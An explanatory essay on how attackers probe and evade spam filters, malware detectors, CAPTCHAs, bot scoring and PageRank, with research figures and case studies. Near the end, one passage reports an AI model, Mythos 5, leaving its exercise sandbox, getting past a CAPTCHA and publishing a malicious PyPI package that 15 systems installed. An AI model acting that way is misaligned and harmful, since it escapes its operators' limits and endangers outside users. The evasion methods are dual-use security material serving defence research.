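The simpler procedure seems to suit most spammers better. Against maximum entropy, it needs 20 words instead of 9 but only about a sixteenth as many tests, and more than 60% of the time it found 100 good words in under 1,000 tests. Whether even that is worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts.

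The researchers also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words than with the weaker penalty, but still fewer than attacks on naive Bayes. The researchers expected that shrinking the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

These results come from simulation, where every test immediately returned a clear verdict. A real mail service also considers a message's origin and the sender's other activity, so a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the word being tested. The counts are therefore probably too low for a live system, but by how much is unknown.

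### The cheapest message that gets through

A list of good words can be reused on any number of messages. A different problem is to take one particular message and find the version that gets through with the least damage to the sales pitch, which is what the watch seller did by retyping a subject line. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tests this takes when the weights are secret. They start from the message the spammer would ideally send, $x^a$, and charge for every departure from it:

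$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|,$$

where $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$. They count a filter as vulnerable if the number of tests needed to find the cheapest passing version, or one close to it, grows only as a fixed power of the number of features.

Filters that add up weights are vulnerable because a word contributes the same amount in every message, so whatever a spammer learns about "meeting" in one test holds in all the others. A filter that accepted exactly two messages and rejected everything else would be at the opposite extreme. A spammer who had one of the two would learn almost nothing about the other from a failed test, and might have to try an exponentially large number of messages to find it. But that filter would also reject practically all legitimate mail.

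The attack is easy if features can vary smoothly, like a length or a percentage. The spammer finds a message just under the threshold and adjusts one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The size of the adjustment shows how much that feature weighs compared with the others. The spammer then needs to change only the one feature with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it.

Words are harder, because a word is either there or not. Lowd and Meek proved that just finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the spammer can do without this knowledge. When every change costs the same, the following search is enough:

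1. Start from any message that passes, and list its differences from the ideal spam.
2. Undo any difference that the message can lose and still pass.
3. Look for a single new change that can replace two existing ones.
4. Repeat until neither step works.

The search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the current version has 21 or more changes and some other passing version needs only 10. The 10 changes lower the spam score by roughly as much as the 21 do, so the strongest of the 10 must lower it more than the two weakest of the 21 combined. The spammer could therefore still replace those two with that one, and the search would not have stopped.

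On the Hotmail filters, this search took a median of 261,000 tests against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy when it could use the whole dictionary. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000, but the messages needed slightly more changes. Half of the results were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy that could not start because no change to the words in the body flipped the verdict.

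Later work extended this beyond simple sums. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers detectors for which either the accepted or the rejected submissions form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The number of tests again grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary, so they can evade a filter even if most of its weights stay secret.

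### What a visible score gives away

Some attackers want a copy of the filter so that they can test against it in private. Rebuilding a model from its answers is called model extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried it on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's machine-learning services. Both services returned a precise confidence value with each answer, as most such services did at the time.

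For a logistic regression model with weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, the confidence $p$ that a submission $x$ is spam satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta.$$

Every answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries solve for all of them. A filter with two features, for example, takes three queries. A message with neither feature gets a confidence of 0.269, which makes the left-hand side −1, so $\beta=-1$. A message with only the first feature gets 0.731, which makes it +1, so $w_1+\beta=1$ and $w_1=2$. A message with only the second gets 0.119, which makes it −2, so $w_2+\beta=-2$ and $w_2=-1$.

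If the filter had shown only verdicts, with the cut-off at 0.5, it would have answered "legitimate", "spam" and "legitimate". The attacker would know that the first feature is bad, but not whether the second is good, neutral or slightly bad.

In experiments on small public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models exactly with an average of 41 queries when they could see confidence values. When they could see only the verdicts, the best method for making an exact copy needed about 2,050 queries, while a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs needed 827. Neural networks were harder to copy. With confidence values, an average of 5,410 queries produced a copy that was more than 99.9% accurate, but without them, even 108,200 queries left an error of around 1%.

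The logistic regression models had at most 112 features, while the Hotmail filters had almost 290,000. Solving for every weight in a filter that size would take about 290,000 queries, even if it showed its scores. But a spammer only wants the good words, the ones that make a message look legitimate. Finding the strongest of these from the maximum entropy filter's verdicts took almost 69,000 tests. If the filter had shown its confidence, one test per word would have revealed the exact weight of all 23,000 words in the dictionary.

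Rounding the scores only partly protects a filter. Rounding confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack on a multi-class version of logistic regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using verdicts alone. Rounding did more to protect decision trees, which classify a submission through a chain of simple questions and so give the attacker no equation to solve. The researchers instead used the confidence value to identify the path a submission had taken through the tree, and rounding made different paths look alike. Without rounding, they copied a spam-detecting tree with 219 endpoints almost perfectly in 21,808 queries.

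### Proofpoint and Cylance

In 2019, weaknesses were found in two commercial security products with secret models, in one through leaked scores and in the other through a copy of the product.

The email filter that Proofpoint sells to organisations wrote scores into message headers, and researchers collected enough of them to train an imitation of one of its spam models. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, warns that an attacker can use such a copy to write malicious emails that receive better scores. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the scores got out because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers still attached.

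The company rated the problem low-severity. It said that the researchers had modelled an interim score that did not directly decide what to block, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient. It advised customers to stop the returned messages and said they could remove the score header without weakening the filter. But AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used their copy to get past the live system. Neither account includes a success rate, so both may be accurate, and the evasion may have worked only occasionally or only for some customers.

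Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could make it accept malware by appending selected text strings to the file. They had found that the model relied heavily on strings and was strongly biased in favour of a particular game. This was in effect a good word attack, since the malware itself stayed the same. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week, and that the researchers chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They therefore had the whole detector to study, which put them in a much stronger position than a spammer with a test account.

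The researchers who bypassed Cylance's antivirus reported success with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the bypass worked about 85% of the time, or 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and would take an attacker little effort either way. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal but changed the product within days. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

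In September, BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had asked to check the fix, had altered malware with the original technique and some others, and that the updated product had caught every sample. This suggests BlackBerry did more than block the published strings. The CERT Coordination Center had expected the patch to make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still made them possible. SE Labs' test doesn't rule them out, because an attacker could download the new version and repeat the analysis.

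Academic detectors have failed in the same way. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten published methods for spotting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. They got past all ten with attacks designed to evade them. Several had looked strong mainly because earlier tests had used attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

### Recent tests

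More recent experiments still find that learned filters can be evaded after a modest number of tests. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested attacks on five phishing detectors, using emails of about 43 words each. Against logistic regression, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, after an average of 78 queries per email, and cut the detector's accuracy from 89% to about 2%. A neural network and a support vector machine (another common type of classifier) were almost as vulnerable. The attack succeeded least often, 38% of the time, against a detector that compared each email with its nearest neighbours in the training data, but that detector's accuracy was only 48% before the attack. These query counts aren't comparable with the thousands in the Hotmail experiments, because each is the number needed to get a single email past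 the filter, not to find a reusable list of words.

Cleaning up the text before classifying it allowed logistic regression to recognise 94% of the altered emails it had missed, and the support vector machine 78%. But the attacker had chosen those alterations by probing detectors without the clean-up, and someone probing the combined system might find others that work.

Many services still make probing easier than it has to be. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that image-recognition services often return confidence scores, which attackers use to find helpful changes more efficiently.

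### Making tests expensive

A defender can't stop a mail filter from giving verdicts, so the practical aim is to make what an attacker learns from them harder to get or useful for less time. Retraining shortens the time it stays useful. Lowd and Meek padded spam with up to 100 words from the lists produced by their probing. Words from the simpler procedure cut the amount of spam that a naive Bayes filter blocked by 63%, and words from the stronger one cut it by 87%. For a maximum entropy filter, both cut it by more than 99%. They then retrained the filters with a further 5,000 messages in which the spam carried this padding. Afterwards, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, and the largest loss was 0.15%.

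This preliminary experiment probably overstated how well retraining works. Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new examples based on what worked best on test data. More importantly, their attacker used words found by probing the old filter, while a real spammer could probe the new one. They say that they assume, "and hope", that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining on padded spam may also raise false positives, as in the earlier poisoning example, an effect Wittel and Wu had listed for further study.

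Rate limits slow down the search for new words. Suppose a provider allows each account 100 test messages a day before it becomes suspicious. One account would then need a month to run the 3,083 tests in the table, and the provider could retrain the filter repeatedly in that time. But an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in less than a day, since much of the work can run in parallel. Rate limits therefore work best against attackers who can't easily get more accounts. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), which proposes a defence for deployed classifiers, assumes that attackers can send unlimited queries but try to send few, because repeated queries cost money and may expose them.

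Many providers hide a filter's verdicts from senders, which is easy to do, but an attacker who owns an account behind the filter can still see them by checking its spam folder. Recipients need that folder to rescue legitimate mail, and if verdicts were hidden from them too, any message wrongly marked as spam would disappear without trace. Giving some wrong verdicts at random would also harm ordinary users, whose mail would be misfiled, while an attacker could repeat each test and take the majority answer.

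Delaying the filtering is more promising. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) proposed filtering mail when the user opens the mailbox instead of when it arrives, since by then thousands of people may have seen and reported the same spam. This would also make probing less reliable, because a test message that only the attacker receives collects no reports and can pass even though the same text would fail in a mass mailing.

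Per-user filters more directly reduce what a spammer gains from testing, because if every mailbox has different weights, a test account shows only what that one mailbox accepts. Wittel and Wu likewise considered organisations that use one filter for everybody easier targets. Graham trained a filter on his own mail, and it caught over 99.7% of his spam. Passages that spammers pasted in from books and news articles had little effect, because they didn't look much like spam but didn't look like his correspondence either. However, most people label very little mail, which is why Lowd and Meek trained shared filters, and a new user has to start with a shared filter anyway.

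None of this helps when the detector runs on the attacker's own computer, as Cylance's did, because the defender can't count the tests. The CERT Coordination Center advised Cylance's customers to add a separate check at the mail server, the web proxy or elsewhere on the network, where the defender could see any probing.

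## Why did CAPTCHAs stop telling people from programs?

A spam filter becomes easier to evade once outsiders learn its weights. The computer scientists who coined the word CAPTCHA wanted a test that would be just as hard to beat if attackers knew how it worked. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and "public" means that anyone, including an attacker, may read the code. The program hides only the random choices it makes for each puzzle.

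Those choices serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. For example, a program might pick a word at random, draw it, distort the drawing and ask the visitor to type the word. An attacker who has the source code knows how the program picks and distorts words, but still has to read the word in the image. The program can grade the answer without being able to read, because it chose the word itself.

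Von Ahn and colleagues also described a test that would not qualify as a CAPTCHA. The visitor sees a paragraph taken from a large, secret book or produced by a text generator, and has to say whether it makes sense. Such a test might have stopped the programs of 2003, but an attacker who got hold of the book could defeat it by looking the paragraph up, without writing a better program.

A proper CAPTCHA should fail only when AI improves. Under the 2003 definition, any program that passes the test too often can be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, because either the test still tells people from programs or someone has solved a useful problem. They couldn't prove that any such problem would stay hard, and they noted that many AI researchers expected all of them to be solved eventually.

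Cryptographers rely on unproven assumptions too, but when computers get better at factoring numbers, they can switch to longer numbers. An AI problem has no such dial. The closest substitute is to set several puzzles in a row. Suppose people solve 90% of the puzzles and the best program solves 30%. If a visitor has to solve at least four out of five, a person gets through with probability

$$5(0.9)^4(0.1)+(0.9)^5\approx 0.92,$$

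and the program with probability 0.03. Repetition can widen any gap in this way, at the price of more puzzles. But it widens the gap in whichever direction it already runs, so it backfires once programs do better than people.

This design uses the ability to read distorted text as a proxy for being a person. A program that reads the word has the ability the test measures, so it hasn't gamed the test in the earlier sense. The proxy fails because programs can now read distorted text too, and hiding the test's code would not change that.

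### From words to letters

Yahoo protected its free email accounts with EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA from von Ahn's group that showed one distorted English word. In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, published a program that read the word correctly 92% of the time. Their program also solved 33% of the puzzles from Gimpy, a harder version that overlaid words on one another and asked for three of them. Even at 33%, a bot that can keep trying needs only about three attempts per account on average.

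Mori and Malik matched the outlines in the picture against stored shapes, using a method developed for recognising objects in general. That part of their result was the kind of advance the design was meant to encourage. But they also relied on knowing that EZ-Gimpy drew its words from a list of only 561. A program that has identified a few letters can often work out the rest from such a list. Random strings of letters would have removed that shortcut.

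Other researchers soon found that computers could learn to recognise single distorted letters very well, and that the difficult part was segmentation, or working out where one letter stops and the next begins. Designers responded by crowding letters together and drawing lines across them. In 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University showed that these changes did not protect Microsoft's CAPTCHA. Their program separated the letters correctly in more than 90% of the puzzles, and they estimated that a complete attack would succeed more than 60% of the time.

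The attack on Microsoft's CAPTCHA depended mainly on knowing how the puzzles were designed. For example, every puzzle had eight characters, so the program could look for exactly eight pieces. Anyone could learn such details by collecting puzzles from the sign-up page. A defender can often defeat this kind of attack by slightly changing the puzzle.

General solvers, which work on many different text CAPTCHAs, were harder to defend against. Elie Bursztein and colleagues presented one in 2014. By 2018 another team could train a solver with as few as 500 real puzzles and break all 11 text schemes used by the 50 most popular websites. The attack needed example puzzles, which every website with a CAPTCHA shows to its visitors.

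Around the end of 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google described a neural network for reading house numbers in Street View photographs. The same kind of network, trained on text puzzles from Google's own CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, solved 99.8% of the hardest category. The attack combined better general image recognition with an unlimited supply of examples, since Google could generate as many labelled puzzles as it liked. An outsider would have had fewer examples, but the result showed that distorted text no longer separated people from programs.

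### Pictures of traffic lights

In the next version, reCAPTCHA v2, visitors have to find objects in photographs. In some puzzles, they pick every picture in a grid of nine that contains, say, stairs. Other puzzles cut a single photograph into 16 squares, or replace each picture the visitor clicks with a new one.

Software for finding objects in photographs was improving quickly at the time. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports that a bot solved 656 of 788 puzzles, or 83%, in about 20 seconds each. It did better on puzzles whose pictures stayed the same (85%) than on those whose pictures were replaced (71%). On the setting that Google labels easiest for users, reCAPTCHA sometimes accepted an answer that missed one picture or included a wrong one. This helps people who overlook the corner of a bus, but it also helps bots.

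Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported a success rate of 100%. The three researchers at ETH Zurich further trained YOLOv8, a free object-recognition model small enough to run on a modest computer, on about 14,000 labelled pictures. Most came from a public collection of reCAPTCHA images, and the bot gathered others as it worked. The puzzles asked about only 13 kinds of object, such as buses, bridges and hydrants. This short list helped the attackers in much the same way that the 561 words had helped Mori and Malik.

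The bot eventually got through in all 100 runs, but reCAPTCHA kept offering it new puzzles. The model's first guess about a picture was right 82.4% of the time, so the bot often failed a puzzle, and it skipped puzzles about objects for which it had no suitable model. Plesner and colleagues compare the 100% success rate with the 68% to 71% of earlier studies, but a bot with unlimited retries should be expected to beat one scored on single puzzles.

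The ETH Zurich bot still needed examples of the puzzles. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes an attack on reCAPTCHA that uses two freely available models, CLIP and OWLv2, without training either on the puzzles. Both can look for whatever a written description names, and both have fewer than a billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading chatbot. If such models can solve the puzzles, an attacker can rely on general vision models that someone else has already trained, without inside knowledge or a collection of old puzzles.

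CAPTCHAs may have helped produce the computer vision that now solves them. Companies have long used them to get people to label data, and Plesner and colleagues mention the suspicion that Google used the traffic pictures to train self-driving cars. In the 2003 design, progress in AI was meant to compensate for a broken test, but the labels people supplied by solving the tests may also have contributed to that progress.

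### Hiring people to pass

An attacker who can't write a program to solve CAPTCHAs can pay a company whose low-paid workers solve the puzzles that customers' bots forward to them. A 2010 study of these companies by Marti Motoyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found retail prices as low as $1 per thousand solutions. Services now advertise prices as low as 50 cents per thousand and use software as well as people. Some attackers avoid paying by copying the puzzle to their own website, where unsuspecting visitors solve it.

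Neither secrecy nor a harder puzzle helps here, because a real person gives the answer. A CAPTCHA can show that a person was involved somewhere, but not that the visitor is one. Motoyama and colleagues therefore proposed judging CAPTCHAs by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the puzzle protects. If each solution costs a tenth of a cent, a CAPTCHA would stop someone who earns a hundredth of a cent from each spam comment, but would barely deter someone who can resell each new email account for ten cents.

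hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, defends them on the same grounds. It says that software has kept getting better at solving puzzles over the past decade, but that puzzles still raise attackers' costs and slow them down. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The argument is nevertheless consistent with the solving market, where even a very low price is too high for the least profitable kinds of abuse.

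Ordinary visitors pay as well. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds that popular websites used. They then set the results beside the best published results for bots:

| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
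| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not measured | 5.3 | 96% |

The bots appear to be better at everything, but the comparison is rough because the bot results come from other researchers' tests, often on older versions of the puzzles. The human accuracy figures for distorted text are also pessimistic because Searles and colleagues didn't know the right answers. They gave each puzzle to three people and measured how often at least two agreed. Agreement averaged 65%, but rose to 85% when they ignored capitalization. The 71% to 85% for the checkbox matches the share of participants whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, so it probably reflects how often Google suspected participants of being bots more than how accurate they were.

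Even so, the figures suggest that a puzzle people solve more often than bots would be hard to find. Setting more puzzles would not help, either. People solve 81% of picture puzzles and bots solve 85%, so requiring two correct answers in a row would let through 66% of people and 72% of bots.

Harder puzzles also drive people away. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, although the researchers were paying them. Those who met the puzzles while creating accounts, as on a real website, were more than twice as likely to quit as those told that their task was to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving times rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 in everyday use, found that 40% of participants considered the picture version annoying, compared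 with fewer than 10% for the checkbox. People who can't see the picture have a more serious problem, because every visual puzzle wrongly classes them as programs.

### Scores that nobody sees

Google responded by watching visitors instead of testing them. reCAPTCHA v2 often shows a regular user only a box to tick and reserves the pictures for visitors who look suspicious. reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle. It scores visitors on how they use the site, and the website decides how low a score must be before it blocks the visitor or asks for more proof. Turnstile, a rival service from the internet company Cloudflare, also runs its checks in the background. It looks at how the browser behaves and makes it do small calculations.

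These services reverse the 2003 design by keeping the rule secret, as commercial spam filters do. The companies describe the kinds of signal they collect but not the weights. The proxy for being human has also changed, from an ability that programs lacked to the traces that an ordinary person with an ordinary browser tends to leave.

Plesner and colleagues identified some of these traces by testing reCAPTCHA v2 on Google's demonstration page. When their bot always used the same internet address, it got through the first 20 runs with a moderate number of puzzles. On the next run, reCAPTCHA kept setting new puzzles, and the researchers stopped after about 200. They then used a VPN to make each run appear to come from a different address, and changed one aspect of the bot's behaviour after another. The table shows how many puzzles it took the bot to get through once.

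| Visitor | Mean | Median | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, new address for each run | 19.2 | 13 | 91 |
| The same, moving the mouse in straight lines | 9.7 | 7 | 60 |
| The same, moving the mouse in curves | 8.4 | 5 | 58 |
| The same, with a real user's cookies and history | 2.7 | 2 | 8 |
| A person, using the same browser set-up | 3.5 | 2 | 15 |

A few hundred runs were enough to show that Google's system used the IP address, mouse movements and, above all, browsing history. The researchers did not learn the exact weights and did not need them. The difference between straight and curved mouse movements and the bot's small lead over the person could both easily be due to chance. The bot was also compared with only one person, who used the same automated browser and VPN and so probably looked suspicious too.

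The ETH Zurich researchers gave their bot a browsing history copied from somebody's browser. Browsing history should otherwise be a fairly robust feature, because it takes a real person months or years to build up. A criminal with access to infected computers could copy histories on a larger scale. The researchers did not test how often a bot can reuse the same history before Google stops trusting it, which would determine how expensive the attack is.

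reCAPTCHA v3 shows visitors nothing, but it is easier to probe in one respect, because it reports its score to the website's owner and anybody can own a website. An attacker can install it on a page, visit with a bot, and see how each change in the bot's behavior affects the score. In 2019 Ismail Akrout and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program to move the mouse in ways that earned a high score. They reported a 97.4% success rate.

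The evidence on AI agents, programs that operate a browser for a user, is thin and comes from Roundtable, which sells a competitor to Google's reCAPTCHA. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* claims that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers, citing a test with OpenAI's Operator. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports large differences between five hidden detectors, including its own and Google's.

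Hidden scoring probably works best against software that isn't trying to hide. Most commercial agents have no reason to disguise themselves, and many are acting for legitimate customers. The people most motivated to get past the detector will pay for a good disguise. A hidden detector could therefore block a shopping assistant but let through a bot that tests stolen passwords.

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if Google had published the weights. Attackers would probably have needed less probing, and some who can't probe would have got through. But professionals would have saved only a few hundred visits to a demonstration page, and nobody has measured how many less determined attackers the secrecy keeps out. Website owners can't easily find out from their own traffic, because bot detectors can count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern,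 which excludes successfully disguised bots (Fortune, 2026).

Secrecy more clearly harms people with unusual browsers. Someone who deletes cookies, uses a VPN or has just bought a computer may get a bad score without learning why. Plesner and colleagues note that websites often give these visitors a second chance with a reCAPTCHA v2 puzzle. This is fairer than locking them out, but a bot that fails the hidden test also gets the puzzle, which it can solve.

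### What large models find difficult

Two reports from 2026 seem at first to show that picture puzzles still work. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) tested large AI models on three kinds of puzzle from dark-web sites. Visitors to such sites often switch off JavaScript, which lets web pages run programs in the browser, because sites can use it to track them. Without JavaScript, a site can't track mouse movements or time clicks, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, so it has only the puzzle to tell people from programs.

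One puzzle asks the visitor to click the only ring with a gap. Another shows a picture with its round centre rotated and asks how far to turn it back. The third asks which of nine squares contain insects. For the ring and rotation puzzles, the two researchers, from Bern University of Applied Sciences, wrote short programs that needed no training.

| Solver | Open ring | Rotation | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
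| Purpose-built program | 100% | 100% | none written |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The rotation program reads the changes in brightness along the rim of the centre and along the edge of the hole around it. Call these $b(\phi)$ and $a(\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the position on the circle. For every possible turn $\theta$, it calculates

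$$r(\theta)=\sum_{\phi} a(\phi)\,b(\phi-\theta),$$

which is largest when strong changes on one side of the cut meet strong changes on the other. The turn with the largest total is the answer. This takes 0.006 seconds, while Gemini took 67 seconds and was right less often. The puzzle accepts only eight different turns, so a program that guessed at random would still get one in eight right.

The models mostly understood what they were looking at. One version of Grok correctly described the open ring as cyan and in the lower middle of the picture, but gave coordinates too inaccurate for a click. On the insect puzzle, the version without reasoning often found the insects but gave the wrong number for the square. When the researchers showed the models all eight versions of a rotated picture and asked which looked right, every model scored higher, between 50% and 80%.

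Fehrensen and Hubler then let the models call the purpose-built programs. GPT-4o and Grok submitted the programs' answers and scored 100% on rotation. Gemini scored 80% because it sometimes replaced the program's answer with its own. In one puzzle, the best fit was at 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the program correctly proposed 135. Gemini rejected that answer because of the slight misfit and chose 315.

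The study used only ten puzzles of each kind, so a score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The researchers chose it because OpenAI's newer models don't let users fix the setting that controls randomness. The results do show that a puzzle that is hard for a large model can be trivial to solve with a few lines of geometry, which an attacker is free to use instead.

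The other report concerns Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic was testing in a cybersecurity exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had reached the real internet, although the exercise instructions said they had no access. Mythos 5 had tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an account to do this, and *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that signing up involved a CAPTCHA.

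*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press account of the model attempting a puzzle that showed several shapes and asked for the one that didn't match. The model went over the same images repeatedly without choosing an answer, until the puzzle expired and it had to start over. At one point it also failed to recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 eventually registered an account despite the CAPTCHA and published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an agent had time to spend on a puzzle. The model had more trouble opening an email account, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a way to pay for a number, so it looked for an email provider that didn't require one and that PyPI hadn't blocked.

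Schneier also mentions unofficial, unconfirmed reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. One of his readers, who said they had worked in biology for years, could not get past the fourth level, where players had to pick out vegetables.

The Bern and Anthropic reports cover only what a general model can do, mostly without help. An attacker can also combine a model with a purpose-built program and pay a person to solve whatever is left. To be useful to a website owner, a puzzle would have to defeat all three and still be easy for the website's visitors.

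### Asking for a credential

Website owners may also want to admit a growing number of automated visitors. Fortune reports that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for AI agents, and that more than half of those developers worry about agents getting in without permission. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, argues that sites should decide whether a visitor has permission to be there instead of asking whether it is a bot.

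Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare proposed in 2025, lets an agent identify itself. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken it up. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it makes, and the procedure has three steps:

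1. The agent sends its request with a signature, the address of the published key and an expiry time.
2. The website fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.
3. The website looks up its own policy for that operator and admits, limits or refuses the agent.

The signature covers the name of the website, so nobody can copy it from one site and use it on another. Once it expires, it stops working on the original site too. Reading the whole specification doesn't help an attacker forge a signature, and an operator whose private key leaks can replace the key. Web Bot Auth therefore has what the 2003 design was meant to have, an open procedure with a small secret. It achieves this by no longer trying to tell people from programs by what they can do.

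A signature proves which operator sent the agent, but not that the agent will behave well. A spammer can create a pair of keys as easily as anyone else, so the website still has to decide which operators to trust. If websites leave that decision to a few large companies, a new operator may find it hard to get its agent admitted anywhere.

Signing is also voluntary. A bot posing as a person can leave its requests unsigned, as practically all people on the web do. Telling them apart would take another test or credential. In 2026, Google announced such a credential for people, in new versions of reCAPTCHA that ask the visitor to scan a code with a phone. Android phones need Google Play services to do this, so a person who has chosen an Android phone without them can't pass.

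## What happened to search ranking once its signals were known?

Google keeps the scoring behind reCAPTCHA secret, but its founders published their search engine's first ranking rule while they were graduate students at Stanford. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described the engine and gave the formula for PageRank, which scores each web page by the links pointing to it.

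Other search engines of the time kept their rules secret, and people gamed them anyway. Brin and Page quote the chief scientist of Lycos, who wrote that the services closely guarded the details of their databases. They also report that many companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit, and that page authors abused any text that engines read but visitors didn't see. This weakens the case for blaming the later flood of link spam on the 1998 paper.

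### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank treats a link as a sign that somebody thought a page worth reading. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents it as a mechanical way to measure the human interest and attention devoted to pages. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page links to many others.

Brin and Page explain the score with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random, sometimes gets bored, and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there. If pages $T_1$ to $T_n$ link to page $A$, $C(T)$ is the number of links on page $T$, and $N$ is the number of pages on the web, then

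$$PR(A)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)}+\dots+\frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right).$$

The damping factor $d$, usually 0.85, is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. (The formula printed in 1998 leaves out the division by $N$, although the scores only add up to one, as the paper says they do, if it is there.)

A page with no incoming links scores $0.15/N$, and the average page scores about $1/N$. Now suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back only to them. Call the target's score $p_0$ and the score of each farm page $p$. Then

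$$p=\frac{0.15}{N}+\frac{0.85\,p_0}{1000},\qquad p_0=\frac{0.15}{N}+0.85\times 1000\,p.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $0.2775\,p_0=127.65/N$, so the target scores $460/N$. That is about 3,000 times what it would score with no incoming links, even though no page outside the farm links to it.

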